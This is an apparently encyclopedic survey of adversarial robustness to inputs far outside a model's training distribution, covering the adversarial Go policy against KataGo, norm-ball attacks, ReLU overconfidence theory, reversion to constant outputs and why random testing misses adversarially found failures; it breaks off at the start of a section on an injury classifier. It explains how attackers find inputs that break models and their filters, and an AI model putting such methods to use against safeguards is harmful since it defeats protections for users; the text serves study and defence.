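# Robustness to adversarially chosen inputs far outside the training distribution

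## What the problem is

A machine-learning system learns from a limited range of inputs, but in use it can be given inputs unlike any of them. It is robust to such inputs if it behaves acceptably on all of them, including those an attacker picks to make it fail. Nobody knows a general method for achieving this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. The same opponent lost to most amateurs, because its strategy was bad Go that led KataGo into a fatal blunder.

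### The basic terms

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produces a model's training inputs, or that researchers treat as producing them. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training distribution is roughly the distribution of board positions in those games. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. Some OOD inputs, such as an ordinary photograph with a little computed noise added, are still close to typical training inputs. A far OOD input differs substantially from all typical training inputs.

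A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the adversary knows, what it may do and what resources it may use. In the Go case, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. While learning, it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights, which researchers call gray-box access. It used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A white-box threat model is harsher, since the adversary sees the weights and every defence, and a black-box model is milder, since the adversary sees only outputs.

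An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why the order of moves matters. If the attacker commits to a procedure first, that procedure defines one more distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. But an attacker who moves second can fit each input to the finished model, which leaves the defender no fixed distribution to learn. For example, KataGo's developer trained later versions on positions from the known attack, and the original adversary's win rate fell to 0. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then retrained that adversary against the improved program, and its win rate rose back to 92 percent (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

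The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target tasks on which an attack succeeds. The two rates can be very different. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of working, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts per task will succeed at least once on about 99.4 percent of tasks. With language models, it is also unclear what counts as a success. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many automatic graders count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless.

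### Distance, choice and acceptable behaviour

How far an input lies from the training data and who chose it are separate questions, though discussions of robustness often conflate them. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) separated them in *Better the Devil you Know*, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. On ordinary test pictures, the classifier's average confidence in its answer was 0.99. Pictures from outside the ten categories still received one of the ten labels, but with an average confidence of 0.53. When the researchers altered these outside pictures to make the classifier answer "cat", the confidence rose to 1.00. Distrusting low-confidence answers would therefore have given a user some protection against unfamiliar pictures that turned up by chance, but none against those an adversary had prepared.

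A sufficiently rare failure may be tolerable when inputs arise by chance, but an adversary needs only one failure that can be found and repeated. Evidence that failures are rare is therefore not enough to show that a system is robust to adversaries. Nicholas Carlini argued in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if someone trying to make a system fail cannot do so, it will not fail through bad luck either. This is a reason to care about adversaries even where no attacker is expected.

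What counts as acceptable behaviour depends on the system. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no right answer for a picture of a mushroom, so the only good response is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the input to someone else. A crude drawing of a cat does have a right answer, though abstaining on it might do little harm. A Go program has to move and cannot play perfectly. Tseng and colleagues found it "not immediately obvious" what robustness should mean in Go and settled on several complementary standards. The program should make no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and training an adversary that beats it should take a great deal of computing power. More speculatively, the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer during the game.

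A language model is usually judged robust if its actions are harmless. When someone asks for dangerous instructions, for example, any reply that doesn't supply them is acceptable. Rando and colleagues report a view that this makes the problem conceptually simpler than image classification, because the model only has to avoid one behaviour whatever the context, while a classifier must give each image the correct label. They are more pessimistic themselves, mainly because nobody can write down a formal test for "harmful".

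Three well-studied problems differ in these respects. Small-perturbation robustness is correct behaviour on every input within a fixed small distance of a normal one. An adversary picks the input, and only the right answer counts as success. In Carlini's example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, it labels the photograph guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

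Under natural distribution shift, unusual inputs occur without anyone choosing them to make the model fail, and they may be slightly or very unlike the training data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives stop signs as an example. Drivers see stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or spelled out in lights. They also see some they should ignore, such as those printed on a shirt, fixed to the side of a bus or held upside down by a traffic officer.

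An adversary chooses far OOD adversarial inputs, and they don't have to be close to normal inputs. Examples include KataGo's losing positions and the spam images that Gilmer and colleagues describe, which spammers compose from scratch to get past a filter. Depending on the system, acceptable behaviour may be a right answer, a harmless action or an abstention.

### Why most research took the small-perturbation case

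Restricting the adversary to small changes gives the defender a precise set to defend. Let *x* be a normal input with correct label *y*, let *f* be the model, and let *L* be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The attacker may add a change *δ* whose size, under some mathematical norm, is at most *ε*, and looks for the worst one:

*δ*<sub>adv</sub> = argmax *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

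The defence's error rate is the probability that *f*(*x* + *δ*<sub>adv</sub>) differs from *y* for a randomly drawn normal pair (*x*, *y*). For images, a common limit is a change of at most 8/255 of each pixel's range. The permitted inputs around *x* form a set called a norm ball.

Limiting the attacker to the ball makes robustness easier to study. If *ε* is small enough, no permitted change can turn a cat into something else, so every point in the ball has the label *y* and no human has to check it. The search for bad points is also largely automatic, because an attacker can adjust the input to raise the loss using the same procedure that adjusts a model's weights to lower it during training. Two laboratories that agree on *ε* can compare their defences directly. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced this metric meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate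 and whose solution they hoped would carry over to harder problems.

Even the toy problem was still largely unsolved in 2025, according to Rando and colleagues. Finding the exact worst point in the ball is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so researchers test defences against approximate attacks, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. By 2018 a handful of papers had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Carlini describes a later defence, published at a leading security conference, whose accuracy fell from 92 to 5 percent after a one-character change to the attack code. Carlini also says that more than nine thousand papers in ten years brought very limited progress, and that the best results on CIFAR-10 levelled off after 2020.

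### What lies outside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues objected that researchers had come to treat the toy problem as a real security problem. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives a random normal input and may change it only in ways no human could detect. Looser rules allow any change that preserves the content (a pirated boxing match must remain watchable), any input that would not arouse suspicion, or any input that carries a required payload, as working malware must. Under the loosest rule, the attacker may submit anything, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable and found no compelling example. Papers often cited self-driving cars misreading a subtly altered stop sign, but an attacker with that goal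 could knock the sign over instead.

They also tested what was then the best defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it using perturbations inside its ball. An attack that altered only the background, leaving the digit clearly legible, reduced its accuracy to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image, caused an error after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the model.

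Some researchers still see value in studying robustness inside the ball. Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored the critique and had helped propose the metric, added a note defending small-perturbation work as basic research. Rando and colleagues argue that scientific understanding advances faster on well-defined sub-problems, and describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, because an attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a system that fails inside the ball also fails the wider test. But robustness inside the ball is almost no evidence of robustness in the rest of the input space, as the MNIST result shows.

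*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in telling birds from bicycles, in which attacks need not stay within a small ball around an existing image. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive its code and weights and may send any image that unmistakably shows a bird or a bicycle. Since the image need not be close to one with a known label, human judges decide what it shows. An attack succeeds only if the judges all agree and the model gives the other answer, and one such mistake breaks the defence. To rule out models that abstain on everything, the rules allow abstention on at most a fifth of a private set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive 90 days of open attack would win half the prize pool.

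Without the perturbation ball, people have to label every attack, so the organisers had to cap submissions at ten a day per team and choose a task on which people never disagree. The rules also exclude inputs that have no correct label for the judges to agree on, such as a patch of static that a model classifies as a bird with high confidence.

In September 2018, Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* opened a warm-up to entries before the full contest. The warm-up used three fixed attacks: two that change pixels and one that shifts and rotates the image. The scoreboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, dated 14 December 2019, with 100 percent on all three attacks; an undefended network had scored 1.6 and 4.0 percent on the pixel attacks. According to a status note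 from April 2020, preserved in a copy on Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, the organisers were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. In December 2025, a public listing of the repository still dated the last code change to 17 September 2020. There is no sign of a launch, a winner or a cancellation, so the full contest most likely never ran.

The perfect warm-up score is poor evidence about how it would have gone. Qin and Uesato could study all three attacks beforehand, which is the easy game in which the attacker moves first, and Brown and colleagues had predicted that many warm-up entries would fit those attacks and fail on others. (A 2021 event with a similar name, the *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), was a separate competition with organisers from Alibaba and Tsinghua University.)

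### When is an input outside the distribution?

Taken literally, the definition of an OOD input covers nearly every input, since any particular photograph is extremely improbable under a distribution over photographs. "Rarely or never" therefore has to refer to kinds of input, and people can group inputs into kinds in more than one way. Sehwag and colleagues follow a convention that OOD data must not belong to any category the model was trained on. Under that convention, a bizarre drawing of a bird is not OOD for a bird classifier, however little it resembles the training pictures.

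Geometry appears to offer something firmer. The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points, the smallest bulge-free shape that contains them. One could call prediction inside the hull interpolation, call prediction outside it extrapolation, and expect trouble only outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this test fails completely for data with many dimensions. They start from a theorem about *N* points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull of the others tends to

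1 if *N* > 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*, and 0 if *N* < 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*.

At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a small image has hundreds of dimensions. The threshold is so high because, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, where a new point easily falls outside the hull of the old ones.

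Real data behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained image network's 512-dimensional internal representation and kept a few dimensions at random. With 10 dimensions, 90 to 95 percent of test images from three standard collections lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions, only 14 percent did for MNIST, 0 percent for CIFAR and 1 percent for ImageNet. Image classifiers still get most of these test images right, so lying outside the hull predicts very little about failure, and a useful definition of "far" must require more than that.

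Language models raise a different difficulty, because they train on so much text that it is hard to say what lies outside it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as "blurry" under web-scale training. The boundary also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large part of the web. In post-training, developers use far smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A request in Swahili is ordinary pretraining material, yet it may be unlike any of the examples used to teach refusal. A statement that a prompt is OOD is therefore incomplete unless it names the stage. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) specify that their test conversations lie outside the post-training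 data but not all outside the pretraining data. They justify this choice by arguing that models acquire most of their safety behaviour in post-training.

Specifying the training stage does not always settle whether an input is outside the training distribution, because developers rarely publish their training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, relies on an estimate. It argues statistically that, for at least 90 percent of open-source models, no more than 5 percent of its reference images overlap in meaning with the training data. For closed models, outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether an input is outside the distribution. Text also has no agreed measure of distance comparable to pixel differences for images. The obvious substitute is how low a probability the model assigns to a passage, but this is nearly circular, because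 it uses the model's own output to define which inputs are unfamiliar to it.

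## How neural networks behave far from their training data

A neural network produces an output for every input it can receive, however unlike the training data, and a classifier attaches a confidence to that output. Ideally, the confidence would fall as inputs became less familiar. A well-known proof shows that a common kind of network assigns almost full confidence to its answer very far from the training data. Well-known experiments found that, as inputs become less like the training data, networks' outputs tend towards a cautious prediction that does not depend on the input. Both results hold, despite their apparent conflict, because they describe different inputs. This difference matters most when an adversary chooses the input.

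### Why confidence can grow with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) contains the proof. A ReLU network alternates linear layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs). A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias, to each result. A ReLU then replaces each negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The last layer gives one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability.

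For any given input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it outputs zero). As long as none of them switches, the network computes *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*, where the matrix *V* and the constants *a* are fixed. The network is therefore a piecewise affine function, which means its input space divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own *V* and *a*.

Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number *α* gives points *αx* along a ray, a straight line running outwards from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one.

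Inside that last region, the score of class *k* is *α*(*v*<sub>*k*</sub>·*x*) + *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, where *v*<sub>*k*</sub> is the row of *V* belonging to that class. The leading class *k* therefore beats any other class *j* by

*α*(*v*<sub>*k*</sub> − *v*<sub>*j*</sub>)·*x* + (*a*<sub>*k*</sub> − *a*<sub>*j*</sub>).

The first term grows in proportion to *α*, while the second stays fixed. The confidence in class *k* equals 1 / (1 + Σ e<sup>−gap</sup>), where the sum has one term for each rival class. As the gaps grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

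A classifier can quickly become more confident as inputs move away from its training data. Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single number *x* as input, and class A's score exceeds class B's by *x* − 1. The confidence in A is then 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*x*−1)</sup>), which is about 0.73 at *x* = 2, 0.98 at *x* = 5 and 0.9999 at *x* = 10. If all the training inputs lay between 0 and 2, the classifier would be at most about 73 percent confident on them but almost certain at *x* = 10, where it had no data.

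The theorem requires that no region's matrix *V* have two identical rows, because the gap between those two classes' scores would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate unless its output was constant. Even then, the result covers only almost every direction, because two classes can tie exactly along a few rays. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a fixed number, only slows the rise in confidence. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, since confidence on these inputs is high.

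The theorem also requires that *α* can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. To see how far out the effect begins, the researchers multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a classifier reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers also tested them with the pixels forced back into it. On each of the four datasets they tried, at least 98.7 percent of the resulting images still received more than 95 percent confidence.

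Other architectures behave differently. In a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, the score of each class depends on the distances from the input to the training points *x*<sub>*l*</sub>:

*f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *α*<sub>*kl*</sub> e<sup>−*γ*‖*x* − *x*<sub>*l*</sub>‖²</sup>

Here the *α*<sub>*kl*</sub> are learned weights, and *γ* sets how quickly a training point's influence fades. Far from all the training points, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives each of *K* classes a probability of about 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues also derived a distance beyond which the probabilities are always nearly equal. With ten classes, *γ* = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 at any input more than about 2.2 units from the nearest training point.

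They called giving neural networks the same property an important open problem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) proposed one solution in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, which is to add a "none of these" class. Its score depends on the squares of the network's internal features, so it eventually exceeds the ordinary classes' scores as an input moves farther away in almost every direction. The guarantee applies as that distance grows without limit. On valid images, the method relies on training with examples of unfamiliar pictures, as many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors do.

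### Training a network to be unsure about noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence inside the box by changing the training. In the simpler version, half of each training batch consisted of noise images, and the loss penalised confident answers on them. The stronger version first searched for the variant of each noise image that produced the most confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and then penalised confidence on that variant. This is a form of adversarial training, in which an attacker searches for failures during training and the model learns from them.

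The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
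| Objects from 100 other categories | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on plain noise solved the problem for random noise but barely reduced it for noise altered by an attacker. Training on attacked noise worked for both, even though the test attack ran for five times as many steps as the training attack. It did not reduce the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

Among unrelated photographs, confidence on house numbers fell sharply, while confidence on classrooms and other objects barely changed. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images share more structure with the training images. For example, the confidence of a classifier trained on house numbers fell from 0.722 to 0.148 on classrooms. The theorem still applied after the training because the networks were still ReLU networks. Scaling up noise still drove the CIFAR-10 classifier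 to 99.9 percent confidence, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

### Why unfamiliar inputs often produce cautious outputs

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reported the opposite tendency. They compared networks' outputs with the optimal constant solution, the best output a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

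*c*\* = argmin<sub>*c*</sub> (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*c*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*N*</sub> are the correct training answers and *L* is the training loss. For an ordinary classifier, the solution is the share of each class among the training labels, so ten equally common classes would get 10 percent each. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, the solution is the average of the training answers.

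The experiments covered eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, sketches, clip art and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how far a test set was from the training data, the researchers trained a small separate model to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant solution, and the trend held across three loss functions and several architectures. Some of the networks also predicted a range of uncertainty along with each answer, and that range widened as the inputs became stranger, which is evidence against the explanation that outputs simply shrink towards zero on strange inputs.

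Kang and colleagues traced the drift to shrinking features. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of internal features. Familiar inputs produce features that lie mostly along those directions. The features of an unfamiliar input lie less along them, so the layer passes on a weaker signal, and the loss compounds from layer to layer. If three successive layers each passed on 30 percent of the usual strength, less than 3 percent would remain. The biases do not shrink with the signal, because they do not depend on the input, so they come to dominate the output.

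Measurements on digit and photograph classifiers supported both halves of this account. Rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs weakened the signal in the later layers. When a late layer received no signal, the network's calculated output was close to the constant solution. The researchers also proved, for a simplified kind of ReLU network, that features outside a very narrow set of directions lead to small outputs.

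The loss determines whether the constant solution is a safe output. Kang and colleagues used a task that gives 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, guessing at random scores −3.5 points on average, so a network that learns to predict these rewards will default to abstaining. In their tests, it abstained more often as the images became less like the training data. A standard classifier, whose training labels don't include abstaining, kept choosing labels.

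The researchers also reported two exceptions. In one, they altered MNIST digits with a standard small-perturbation attack, which moved the digits further out of distribution by their measure. The classifier's outputs moved away from the constant solution, and its internal features were larger than normal at every layer. The researchers suggest that the attack's search aligns the features with the weights, which would reverse the shrinking of the features.

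The second exception arose without an adversary. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs moved towards the constant solution when the researchers blurred the faces. When they added speckled noise, it moved away from that solution and predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus happen to contain something the network responds to strongly. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when networks will revert to the constant solution.

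### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

Part of the conflict arises because the two groups moved away from the training data in different ways. Hein and colleagues multiplied an input by a growing number, which keeps its direction the same. In the last region along that ray, the features generally grow too, rather than shrinking as Kang and colleagues describe. Kang and colleagues used changes such as blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch, which alter the input's direction but keep its pixels in the normal range.

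Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, propose dividing the cases by kind of network instead. They expect runaway outputs from networks that predict unrestricted numbers and have no normalisation, which rescales internal features to a standard size. They expect outputs to drift to a constant where normalisation, softmax or high-dimensional inputs limit them.

A network extrapolates accurately only when the true function continues beyond the training data in the form its architecture produces. In experiments, a ReLU network trained on *x*² between −3 and 3 continued beyond 3 in a straight line with a slope of about 6, so it predicted roughly 27 instead of 36 at *x* = 6. A similar network with GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU common in transformers, predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000 at *x* = 200. A ReLU network trained on |*x*|, which consists of two straight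 lines, extrapolated with almost no error.

This division works for networks that predict numbers, but it does not settle the dispute about classifiers. Rocha and colleagues point out that softmax outputs cannot diverge, but a confidence can still approach 1. For classifiers, the distinction between typical and adversarially chosen inputs is more useful. Kang and colleagues measured averages over whole test sets, and average confidence can be low even if confidence is close to 1 on some inputs.

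Hein and colleagues measured the confidence of a single MNIST classifier. Average confidence was 0.991 on digits and 0.463 on random noise, so unfamiliar input alone lowered it considerably. When they searched near the same kind of noise for images the classifier labeled with high confidence, the average rose to 1.000, though the altered images still looked nothing like digits. Sehwag and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test showed the same pattern for pictures of unfamiliar things.

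Reversion to the constant solution is often incomplete even on typical inputs that no adversary has chosen, so it is only a partial safeguard. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the table above was 74 to 80 percent confident on unrelated photographs. That is lower than its confidence on its own test images but far above the 10 percent of the constant solution.

### Transformers and language models

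Neither result carries over directly to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The ReLU theorem requires an input that can grow without limit, but a language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary and cannot be scaled up. Transformers also normalise their features, usually with layer normalisation or a close variant. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation keeps all later scores bounded, so confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 1 as inputs move away from the training data. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, does not bound the scores in this way because it rescales features using statistics from the training data.

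In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded across all inputs. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. They also trained networks of ordinary size on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. The predictions explained 50% of the variation with layer normalisation and 31% without it, although both kinds of network did about equally well on small proteins.

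The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues showed that other weights can fit the same training data equally well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation. Bounded scores can also produce very high confidence. In the two-class example above, a gap of 9 between the scores was enough for 99.99 percent.

Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers share the limits of piecewise affine networks because every transformer block contains a small feed-forward network. But their measurements of GELU come from networks with one hidden layer, a single number as input and no normalisation, so their claim about transformers rests on an analogy.

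The evidence for reversion in language models is more direct but still thin. Kang and colleagues' only text experiment used DistilBERT, a small transformer, to classify Amazon reviews from users absent from the training data, and such reviews are only mildly unfamiliar. A later paper, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), tested Llama 2 7B on questions it lacked the knowledge to answer. The researchers controlled the answers attached to such questions during fine-tuning. When half of those answers were B and half were C, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards the same even split. When the answers were "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply.

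This looks like a constant solution determined by a small part of the fine-tuning data. But the questions resembled the fine-tuning examples in style, and were unfamiliar only in that they went beyond what the model had learned in pretraining. A string of random characters, by contrast, might be far from both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data.

*The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) tested three transformers on meaningful prompts, random characters and nonsense syllables. It measured how concentrated their next-token probabilities were using the formula 1 − *H*/log *V*, where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *V* is the vocabulary size. The score is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of the next token. The models averaged 0.34 on meaningful prompts, 0.27 on random characters and 0.29 on nonsense syllables. Their predictions were slightly less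 concentrated on the meaningless strings, but still far from uniform.

That is not evidence against reversion, because a language model's constant solution is the frequency of each token in the training text, not a uniform distribution. A few tokens are very common and most are rare. Hryszko proposed a comparison with these frequencies but did not carry it out. If the *k*th most common of 150,000 tokens has a probability proportional to 1/*k*, a standard approximation for English, the formula gives about 0.31.

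The scores on nonsense prompts are close to this, but that is weak evidence because meaningful prompts scored nearly the same. The measure therefore hardly distinguishes a model that uses its prompt from one that ignores it. Hryszko also averaged over about 500 generated tokens, and after the first few, the model is largely continuing its own text.

Language models contain neurons that could produce a fallback to the constant solution. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found some neurons that shift the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies, and others that lower the model's confidence by acting through the final layer normalisation. The existence of these neurons does not show that far out-of-distribution prompts activate them in a way that produces the fallback.

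Deliberately chosen inputs can affect a model very differently from random nonsense. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) randomly picked target probability distributions for the next token and used an automated search to find inputs that would make a language model produce them. Across four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, targets that put nearly all the probability on very few tokens were among the easiest to reach, while targets with a moderate spread were the hardest. The closest matches came from adjusting the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the model, which a user who can only type text cannot do. Searches limited to real tokens generally did worse.

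## Why testing on random samples does not limit what an adversary can find

A developer can estimate a model's failure rate, the probability that it fails on an input drawn from a particular distribution, by testing it on many random inputs and counting the failures. An adversary needs only one failing input, so the adversary's success depends on whether one exists and how much work it takes to find.

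If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *N* random inputs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*N*. If the model makes no errors on 10 million random inputs, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million. At that upper limit, it would still fail about 300 times in a billion similar requests.

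The test puts no useful limit on the number of failing inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens. If the test sampled them uniformly, a failure rate of 3 in 10 million would leave about 3 × 10<sup>87</sup> prompts on which the model fails. If the model failed on only one prompt, its failure rate would be 10<sup>−94</sup>, which no random test could detect, but an attacker who knew that prompt could make it fail every time. If the test samples only ordinary prompts, it may include no far OOD inputs at all.

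Even blind guessing works if the attacker can guess often enough. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, a million attempts give a 63 percent chance, and three million give 95 percent. Most attackers can do better because they learn from failed attempts. For example, an attacker who sees a filter's score can keep only the edits that lower it.

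### Errors in a network that passed a test of 20 million inputs

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, used an artificial task whose data distribution is known exactly. A network has to decide which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres share a centre in 500-dimensional space and have radii of 1 and 1.3. All points on a sphere are equally likely, so none is out of distribution.

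The researchers trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then took random points and moved each one in small steps that raised the network's loss, putting it back on its sphere after every step. This search found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The network also failed off the spheres, where it confidently assigned some points to the inner sphere even though they were more than 2 units from the centre.

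A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. It computes

*α*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub>² + *α*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *α*<sub>500</sub>*z*<sub>500</sub>²

and answers "outer" if the sum exceeds 1. The *z*<sub>*i*</sub> are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and the *α*<sub>*i*</sub> depend on the learned weights. The network is free of errors only if every *α*<sub>*i*</sub> lies between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, and the researchers estimated its error rate at 10<sup>−11</sup> or lower. Yet more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range.

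On a typical input, no single coordinate dominates, so the sum roughly averages the coefficients and their errors cancel out. But an adversary can pick the point on the inner sphere where one coordinate is 1 and the others are 0. The sum then equals that coordinate's coefficient, and if this is 1.1, the network gives the wrong answer.

These errors were avoidable, since the same network reached a perfect solution when trained on unlimited fresh points. But training for good average performance did not reliably preserve such a solution. When the researchers started with an error-free network and trained it further, its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again.

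Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, on this task, any model with errors must have them close to most points. If a model misclassifies a share *μ* of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *μ*)/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 in 100 and 0.23 for 1 in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the distance. The reason is that most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors sit in one compact cap around a pole, that cap reaches almost to the equator and so comes close to most points.

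The theorem does not apply directly to real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST digits, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the data but lay 6.59 units away on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors only 1.3 units away, much closer than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, also treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. Even without the theorem, the experiment shows that a network can pass a very large random test and still have errors that a simple search finds.

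### The injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) compared random testing of a text classifier with a deliberate search for its failures. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and the classifier was meant to reject any sentence that described a character being injured. Accepting such a sentence counted as a failure. The researchers made the classifier so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

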